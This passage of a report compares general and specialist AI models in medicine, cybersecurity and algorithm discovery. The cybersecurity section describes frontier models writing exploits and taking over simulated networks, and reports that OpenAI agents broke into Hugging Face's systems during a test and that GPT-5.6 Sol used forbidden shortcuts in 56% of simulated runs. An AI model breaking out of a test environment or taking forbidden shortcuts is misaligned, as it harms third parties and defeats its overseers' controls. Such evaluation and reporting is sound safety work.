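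All ten systems answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. They earned between 29% and 66% of the available points on the short cases, and between 18% and 45% on the laboratory reports. This drop overstates the difference in difficulty because the later stages were scored differently. A single dangerous error reduced a case's score to zero, and some points required the model to name a source. But the guideline questions barely distinguished the systems, and high scores on them didn't predict high scores on the cases.

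Specialist models did well in this test, which came from Chinese hospitals and universities rather than from a company whose model was being compared. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first overall with 56.3%. OpenEvidence, with 44.9%, and Kimi-K3, a general-purpose model, with 44.6%, practically tied for second. OpenEvidence was best on the laboratory reports but seventh on the short cases. Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general from two products, one of which they had to use through its website.

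Other tests of clinical work favour general models. *BRIDGE* (2025) uses text from real medical practice, and *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes it as covering 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. Most medical models did worse than general ones, and even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on everyday clinical documents. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that medical models didn't beat several of the general ones, except for Google's MedGemma, which often came second. It cautions that this doesn't mean medical fine-tuning fails, because the general models were newer and trained on a larger scale.

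None of these tests measures whether patients get better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### Small models, private records and medical images

The best evidence for specialist models comes from hospital records, which no general model can learn from unless a hospital shares them. Oermann's group found that general models beat clinical tools, but it also worked on *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which has nearly the opposite message. Vishwanath and colleagues cite this study.

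Jiang and colleagues trained a family of small models called Lang1 on 80 billion word pieces of clinical notes from the hospital system NYU Langone, mixed with 627 billion from the internet. They tested models on five tasks that matter to hospital managers: predicting which patients will return within 30 days, which will die, how long they will stay and whether an insurer will refuse to pay, and coding patients' other illnesses. Without fine-tuning, both general and medical models did poorly on every task except predicting deaths.

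The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the tasks. A Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by between 3.6 and 6.8 percentage points of AUROC. For a task such as predicting readmission, AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returns than to one who doesn't. This is a stronger test than most because both sides received the same extra training. The result also fits the DatologyAI experiments, since nearly nine tenths of Lang1's original training text was general.

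*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compares language models on sorting patients' online requests into categories for a Chinese hospital. MacBERT, a model with 0.1 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on the hospital's data, did better than two models of about 7 billion parameters that were not. One of the larger models, HuatuoGPT-II, was a medical model. It had far more medical knowledge than MacBERT but hadn't learned the hospital's own rules for sorting requests. The researchers acknowledge that only MacBERT was trained on the hospital's data, so fine-tuning one of the larger models might have closed the gap.

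Models trained for the purpose have also been better at extracting facts from medical text. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 scored 71.3 out of 100 at finding disease names, compared with 90.0 for the best specialised system. The same paper found that medical models consistently beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on medical reasoning. Medical training seems to help when models are the same size, but general models often perform better because they are larger and newer.

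For images, the strongest case is MedGemma, which Google made by giving its small open model Gemma 3 extra medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks and lost only a little of its ability on general tests. According to Google's technical report, the extra training improved chest X-ray classification by 15.5 to 18.1% over the original models. These are Google's claims about its own product. The retinal comparison described earlier was less favourable to specialist models.

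The clearest advantage of small specialist models is their lower cost. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma needs about one five-hundredth of the computation of the most expensive model in Google's comparison. If the larger model cost 5 cents an image, a million images would cost $50,000, compared with $100 at one five-hundredth of the price. The larger model would have to be noticeably more accurate to justify the difference, especially for routine work. In the break-even condition, this difference is a very large running cost s.

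Small models should also be faster. MacBERT does roughly a seventieth of the arithmetic of a 7-billion-parameter model for each word piece it reads, and it produces a category in one step instead of writing out an answer. Hospitals can run a model of that size on their own computers, so patients' records don't have to leave the premises.

### How long a specialist keeps its lead

Developers usually make a specialized model by further training an existing general model, so the specialized model falls behind when a better general model appears. Suppose a general model scores 70 on a test and medical training raises its score to 78. If the next general model scores 80, it beats the specialized model even though the medical training worked. *BRIDGE* cites outdated base models as one reason most medical models do worse than general ones.

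The specialist's developer can repeat the training on the new base, and the same 8-point gain might raise its score to 88. But retraining can be expensive, which *FinGPT* describes as a particular weakness of BloombergGPT because financial information goes out of date quickly. The gain also tends to shrink if the new general model has already learned the same material from public sources. On MedQA, medical training could add at most 2.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 97.4%.

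Fine-tuning can also cause negative transfer. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* suggests that some medical models may have lost part of their general reasoning ability when developers trained them on a narrow set of texts.

A specialized model's lead should last longer when it comes from private records, because a new general model won't have learned from them. A hospital can fine-tune each new model on the same records, but it must choose between a large general base and a small clinical one. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that the small clinical base was better. According to TechTarget, the *Nature Medicine* researchers suggest that hospitals develop models from their own data and use general-purpose models for less sensitive work.

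## Cybersecurity

Bloomberg and Google trained language models on financial and medical text, respectively, to make them good at those subjects. Anthropic says its general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, became extraordinarily good at breaking into software without the company intending it. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In September, OpenAI put its own general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, in its highest risk category for cybersecurity.

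Tests of these models mainly measure how well they find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking control of a computer). Writing exploits is usually harder, because modern software has several layers of defence that limit the damage from any one flaw.

### What Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) adds results from two university-led benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

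| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Fully patched open-source targets of which the model took complete control | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

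The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related skills, and Anthropic hasn't published the training data. In October 2025, the company wrote that a small team had worked to make an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and fixing flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers. If Anthropic did the same for Mythos Preview, it trained the model in part of the skill needed to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues also say that the same improvements make a model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. So the jump in exploit-writing was probably unplanned, but people at Anthropic had been trying to improve its models' general computer security skills for some time.

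### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on diverse data, followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. It mentions no training meant to improve hacking, but the description is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model was the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The company may well have kept such training in later models.

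OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported large gains in programming and cybersecurity together. A common cause could explain this, but so could OpenAI training Astra on both. The case that the cybersecurity skill was unplanned is therefore stronger for Mythos Preview than for Astra.

Astra's ability itself isn't in much doubt. The security company Irregular tested the model for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas, and it found unknown flaws in both and wrote working exploits. The browser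 took 29 hours, plus another 12 because the first version lacked some of the normal protections. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, which may explain part of the difference between its results and Irregular's.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The most useful independent tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, often before release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

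This test measures whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over a long operation, whereas earlier tests mostly measured single skills.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in AISI's first test) | – |

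With only ten attempts each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be due to chance. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the later models is more convincing, because AISI also found it in the average number of steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI saw the GPT-5.5 result as a sign that the gains weren't confined to one family of models. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

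The simulated company was an easy target because it had no security staff and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of separate tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert needs. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

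AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them.

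### The hardened network of December 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Its network had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

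According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, behavior it hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

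AISI considers these results a minimum, because a bigger budget or better software around the model could improve them. But some conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, one standard Windows protection was off, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result is still strong evidence of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test.

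### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known specialist systems come from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025.

Their systems combined three techniques. The oldest is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs the target on enormous numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. If a flaw appears only when four bytes of the input have one exact value, a fuzzer that tries 10,000 random values a second takes about five days on average to find it, because there are about 4.3 billion possible values. Program analysis can be much faster in such cases, because it treats the condition as an equation and solves for the bytes. In a large program, though,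 the equations soon become too complicated to solve.

Language models helped with work that requires reading the code: picking out suspicious parts, writing promising inputs for the fuzzer and drafting patches. Ordinary software then rebuilt the program and checked that it still worked and no longer crashed on the input. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran several combinations of these techniques side by side. Theori, in third place, relied more heavily on language models from the start.

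DARPA reported that the finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Every team used commercial general-purpose models inside its system, which this report calls a general model in a specialist scaffold. The results, though impressive, therefore don't show specialists beating general models.

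Eight months later, Anthropic used a much simpler scaffold for Mythos Preview. The model worked as an ordinary coding agent with a short prompt asking it to look for a flaw, and another copy checked its reports. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw. The cost of about $20 per attempt isn't comparable with DARPA's $152, because the tasks were different and Anthropic's figure excludes the experts who checked the results.

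The change resembles what happened in programming contests, where o3 no longer needed the selection procedure that engineers had built for o1-ioi. The evidence would be more convincing if somebody ran a DARPA finalist and Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget. The DARPA systems also had to deliver patches, which matter more to defenders than reports do. When Anthropic published its results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people were checking the reports before sending them to maintainers.

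### Where conventional tools still do better

Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that security researchers have fuzzed for years. Only a very unusual video file triggers the flaw. Carlini and colleagues present the discovery as a sign of what language models add to fuzzing, and they are probably right that reading the code helps find such flaws.

However, the comparison is unfair to fuzzers. Many of the programs Anthropic tested belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software and had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by 2025. Any flaw left in those programs is almost by definition one that fuzzers had missed. A fair test would run both methods on a program that nobody had fuzzed.

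Fuzzers still use far less computing power per test. One machine can try thousands of inputs a second continuously, and developers can rerun the same tests whenever they change the code. A language model may detect a flaw on one reading of a file and miss it on another.

Conventional tools are also better at confirming that a flaw exists. Anthropic used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't, to separate real flaws from false reports. The company sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Most of the flaws that Anthropic describes are memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. A program that lets the wrong person read a file may never crash, so neither a fuzzer nor AddressSanitizer would detect the flaw, and a person has to judge whether the model's report is right.

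Some methods can prove that a program has no flaws of a certain type, but a language model's failure to find such flaws does not prove that there are none.

### Models made for defenders

Companies have also trained language models specifically for security work. Cisco further trained a general model with 8 billion parameters on security text, and reported in 2025 that it matched a general model almost nine times as large on some security tests. This fits the pattern in medicine, where extra training helps when the models are otherwise similar. But the tests mostly covered knowledge of threats and known flaws, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model can attack or defend a network.

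OpenAI has also released a security-focused model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that it went only to security professionals, in a limited preview. OpenAI is also giving approved defenders access to more of Astra's abilities. This access may help defenders more than giving the model extra training would, since a model that refuses to examine a dangerous flaw is of little use to them, however capable it is.

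### Transfer from programming, or plenty of data

Finding a security flaw is in many ways an extension of ordinary debugging. An attacker studies what code does outside the conditions its programmer planned for, but both work by reading unfamiliar code, guessing what it will do, running it and revising the guess. A model that gets better at this by learning to fix software should therefore also get better at attacking it.

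Some evidence supports this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes tests by the security firm XBOW in which Mythos Preview gained most when it could read the source code. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates for software tasks using data from METR, a research non-profit. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models and more training could have improved both skills separately.

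Greater reliability may explain why the skill appeared so suddenly. If a model completes each of 32 steps 96.3% of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack 30% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but a small general improvement in reliability can still make a model much more likely to finish a long operation.

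The rival explanation is that the models had seen a great deal of security material. The web contains code, public lists of old flaws, detailed accounts by the people who found those flaws, and the patches that fixed them. Software can also check whether an exploit works, so companies can use reinforcement learning here as they do in mathematics and programming.

Some of Astra's skill comes from memory. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then tested it on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

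Finding new flaws rules out simple recall but not the data explanation. A model can learn from thousands of old flaws what a flaw tends to look like, much as a human expert does. The two explanations are probably both partly right. A developer could separate their effects by training one model on all the data and another on all but the security material. No company has published that experiment for a frontier model.

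If a model's cybersecurity skill comes mainly from security text, a developer could remove much of that skill by leaving the text out of the training data. If it comes mainly from programming, removing it would also make the model worse at programming, which few companies would accept.

### Testing each release by field

A developer that improves a general model can't assume it knows which abilities will improve. OpenAI therefore tests new models separately for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI. It rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

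Astra's results show why OpenAI tests the fields separately, since an overall measure of ability would have hidden the differences between them. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High, the level below, in biology and chemistry, but did not reach High in AI self-improvement. It solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored about the same on one protein-prediction task (0.528 to Sol's 0.529).

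The companies then restrict the dangerous functions instead of withholding the whole model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code but won't write exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admits the extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. Anthropic verifies defenders through a programme so that it can block suspicious requests from other people more aggressively.

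Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. It later simulated the test with forbidden shortcuts available. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to use them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

A single test before release may also miss abilities that appear in later versions of a model. AISI saw the stronger results from Mythos Preview after receiving a newer version of the same model. Companies can only test for the fields they think of. OpenAI named cybersecurity as a risk in 2023, long before any of its models was dangerous in that field, but a skill that nobody had listed could go unnoticed for longer.

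Restrictions work only while the company controls access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. By July 2026, it had measured a smaller gap. That comparison didn't include the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so nobody knows yet how long open models will take to match those two. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

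## General-purpose models that write specialist programs

The models that attacked computer networks did the work themselves, one step at a time. But a general-purpose model can also write a program that does a single job and runs without the model. Language models have written chess engines, for example. This makes the distinction between general and specialist systems less clear, because a general system can produce a specialist one.

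Matrix multiplication offers the best comparison because Google DeepMind worked on it both with a specialist system, AlphaTensor (2022), and with general-purpose language models, in AlphaEvolve (2025).

### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer C. The top right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his products, which are as follows:

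- m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆
- c₁₂ = m₁ + m₂
- c₂₁ = m₃ + m₆
- c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃

In c₁₂, for instance, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix splits into four 2×2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas work on the blocks. That takes seven block multiplications of seven ordinary multiplications each, for a total of 49, compared with 64 by the usual method. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly. If a method multiplies 4×4 matrices with R multiplications, the number it needs for N×N matrices grows as N to the power log₄R. This exponent is about 2.807 when R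 is 49 and 2.792 when R is 48. The formulas must keep A's entries on the left and B's on the right, because the order matters when multiplying blocks.

### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such formulas into a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional grid of numbers, T, which has a 1 wherever an entry of A times an entry of B contributes to an entry of the answer, and a 0 everywhere else. For 4×4 matrices, the grid has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, and 64 of them contain a 1.

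Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses which entries of A to combine (a list of coefficients u), which entries of B (v), and which entries of the answer will include the product (w). The game subtracts that product's contribution from the grid. When every cell is zero, the moves add up to a correct method:

T = Σ u ⊗ v ⊗ w, summed over the R moves.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every coefficient in one list by every coefficient in the others. The player loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores highest. Strassen's method wins the 2×2 game in seven moves.

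AlphaTensor plays this game with a version of AlphaZero's algorithm. But most interesting versions of the game have more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so DeepMind added several techniques specific to this problem. Its engineers designed a network for three-dimensional grids. They generated 5 million practice puzzles by multiplying random factors together, which is easy, while recovering the factors from the result is hard. They also rewrote each target in about 100,000 equivalent forms, so that solving any one of them was enough. Training took about a week, with 64 TPU cores for learning and 1,600 processes playing games.

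AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it got no lower than 49 for that size, though it improved on known methods for several other sizes. Fawzi and colleagues also found that this specialist agent did better when trained on many matrix sizes, because what it learned on one size helped with the rest.

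### AlphaEvolve's loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score.

1. A user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns its score.
2. Software picks a program from a database of earlier attempts and puts it in a prompt, along with other attempts and their scores.
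3. A language model proposes changes to the code. Google used two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator scores the changed program, starting with cheap tests so that it doesn't waste time on bad ones. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop repeats.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, because a lower-scoring program may contain the idea that leads to the next improvement. The loop does not retrain the language models, so what the system learns about the problem stays in the database.

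For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for formulas, rather than writing the formulas itself. The program adjusts the coefficients in small steps until the products nearly reproduce the grid. In one published example, AlphaEvolve made 15 rounds of changes, which included replacing the adjustment method, adding random noise to help the search explore, and adding a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator scored each search program by the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the coefficients to exact values, so an approximate solution couldn't pass as a correct one.

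Google DeepMind (2025) described AlphaEvolve's starting point as a "minimal code skeleton". The white paper shows that this skeleton already contained a standard optimiser, a way to choose initial values and a measure of error. People had therefore already chosen the search method that AlphaEvolve improved.

These are some of the results, counted in multiplications:

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
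|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes in all. Matej Balog, who worked on both systems, told VentureBeat that the team was surprised that the more general one did better.

The comparison isn't a clean test of generality, because AlphaEvolve also had three more years of AI progress behind it and searched a larger space. AlphaTensor had to choose its coefficients from a short fixed list, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1), so AlphaTensor couldn't have found it in its ordinary-arithmetic search.

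### How new the 48 multiplications were

Novikov and colleagues present the result as the first improvement on Strassen for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years. This is true only of methods that also work on blocks. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A, and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so each can be reused. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the answer takes two multiplications, as does each of the four rows and four columns, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrix blocks. The AlphaEvolve paper acknowledges in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

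AlphaEvolve may also not have been the first to find a method that does work on blocks, since Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

Dumas and two other mathematicians soon found an equivalent version of the method without complex numbers. This saves work on matrices of real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Their version uses fractions and works in any number system that allows division by 2. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), they reduced the rounding errors, though the new version needs about 20% more operations. They made both improvements by analyzing AlphaEvolve's solution mathematically, not by running the system again.

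The method has little practical value so far because it needs so many additions. For large N × N matrices, Strassen's formulas take about 7 × N^2.807 operations in total, and an efficient version of the 48-multiplication method takes about 8.19 × N^2.792. The new method uses fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 38,000 rows. Winograd's later refinement of Strassen's method takes about 6 × N^2.807 operations, and the new method improves on that only when the matrices have more than a billion rows.

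### Google's system for scientific software

In matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve was competing with another AI system, but another Google project tested the same approach against methods that scientists had developed by hand. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a language model writes scientific software to maximise a score.

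ERA organises its attempts as a tree, in which each rewritten program branches off from the program it changes. A rule inspired by the one in AlphaZero selects which program the model rewrites next. It favours programs with high scores but sometimes selects ones the model has rarely rewritten, so the search can return to an early idea if a later one stops improving. The prompt can include ideas from published research, and Aygün and colleagues say the system reaches expert level when it explores and combines such ideas.

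One test of ERA was in single-cell analysis, in which biologists measure gene activity in individual cells. Data from different laboratories contain technical differences that can look like biological ones. The public leaderboard OpenProblems scores methods by averaging several measures of how well they remove the technical differences and keep the biological ones. ERA produced 40 methods that scored higher than ComBat, the best human-made method on the leaderboard. The best of the 40 scored 14% higher than ComBat by combining it with another existing method. ComBat adjusts each gene's readings to make the laboratories comparable, and the other method links each cell to similar cells from every laboratory.

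Another test was forecasting how many people in the US would go to hospital with COVID-19. Expert teams submit forecasts to a shared hub, which also combines them into an ensemble that is usually hard to beat. The hub scores ranges as well as single numbers. For a range from l to u that should contain the true number with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true number falls outside the range).

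Suppose a team gives an 80% range of 100 to 200 admissions, so α is 0.2. If the true number is 150, the penalty is 100, the width of the range. If it is 210, the penalty is 100 + 10 × 10 = 200. This discourages both very wide ranges and overconfident ones. The final score is a weighted average over several ranges and the central forecast, and lower is better.

ERA generated 14 models that beat both the ensemble and every individual team's model. But Google tested them on past data, while the teams had submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. Even if each of ERA's forecasts used only earlier data, the researchers could choose which models to report after seeing how the season went. A season of live forecasts would be stronger evidence.

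Both results show that a general-purpose model can write specialist software that beats expert work on the experts' own measure. Neither compares ERA with a specialist AI system, so they provide less evidence than AlphaEvolve does about whether general-purpose or specialist AI is better.

### Replications outside Google

Google hadn't given outside researchers access to AlphaEvolve when it announced the system, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Other groups therefore built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the approach evidently doesn't depend on Google's software. The paper also reports a good balance of quality and cost with models that anyone can download.

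In February 2026, Gideoni, Risi and Gal published the most informative replication, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They examined how much of the elaborate search was necessary, using nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, such as fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They gave each method $20 per problem to spend on language models.

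One of their baselines simply asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in generations, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whether or not they scored well. The researchers compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve:

| Method | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result |
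|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 |
| Independent programs | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Programs in generations | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The simple methods did about as well as the complicated one. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less even, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, while the newer methods used a newer generation of Gemini. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, so luck could account for some of the differences. The simple methods fell far short on one problem, which was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached 438.

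### What the route needs

The evaluator must be automatic and fast enough to run on every candidate. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on each. They exclude problems that require experiments by hand. If each candidate took a month to check in the laboratory, checking 1,000 one after another would take 83 years. This is why most of AlphaEvolve's successes are in mathematics and computing, where software can measure a program's speed, count the multiplications in a formula, or formally verify a proof.

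The score also needs to be reliable, since a search that tries many programs will pick out lucky ones. Suppose 100 programs would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a 30-question test. The top scorer will typically get a little over 70%, although it's no better than the others. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in scaffolds that automated methods designed for questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The scaffolds lost much of their advantage on new questions and did worse than a simple majority vote.

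Finally, code must be able to express the solution, or at least a way of finding it. A program can describe any computation, as Hassabis stressed in his argument with LeCun, but a search covers only a small part of the possible programs. The user has to decide whether AlphaEvolve should change the solution itself, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that functions that construct the solution suit highly symmetric solutions and search programs suit irregular ones.

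### Who deserves the credit

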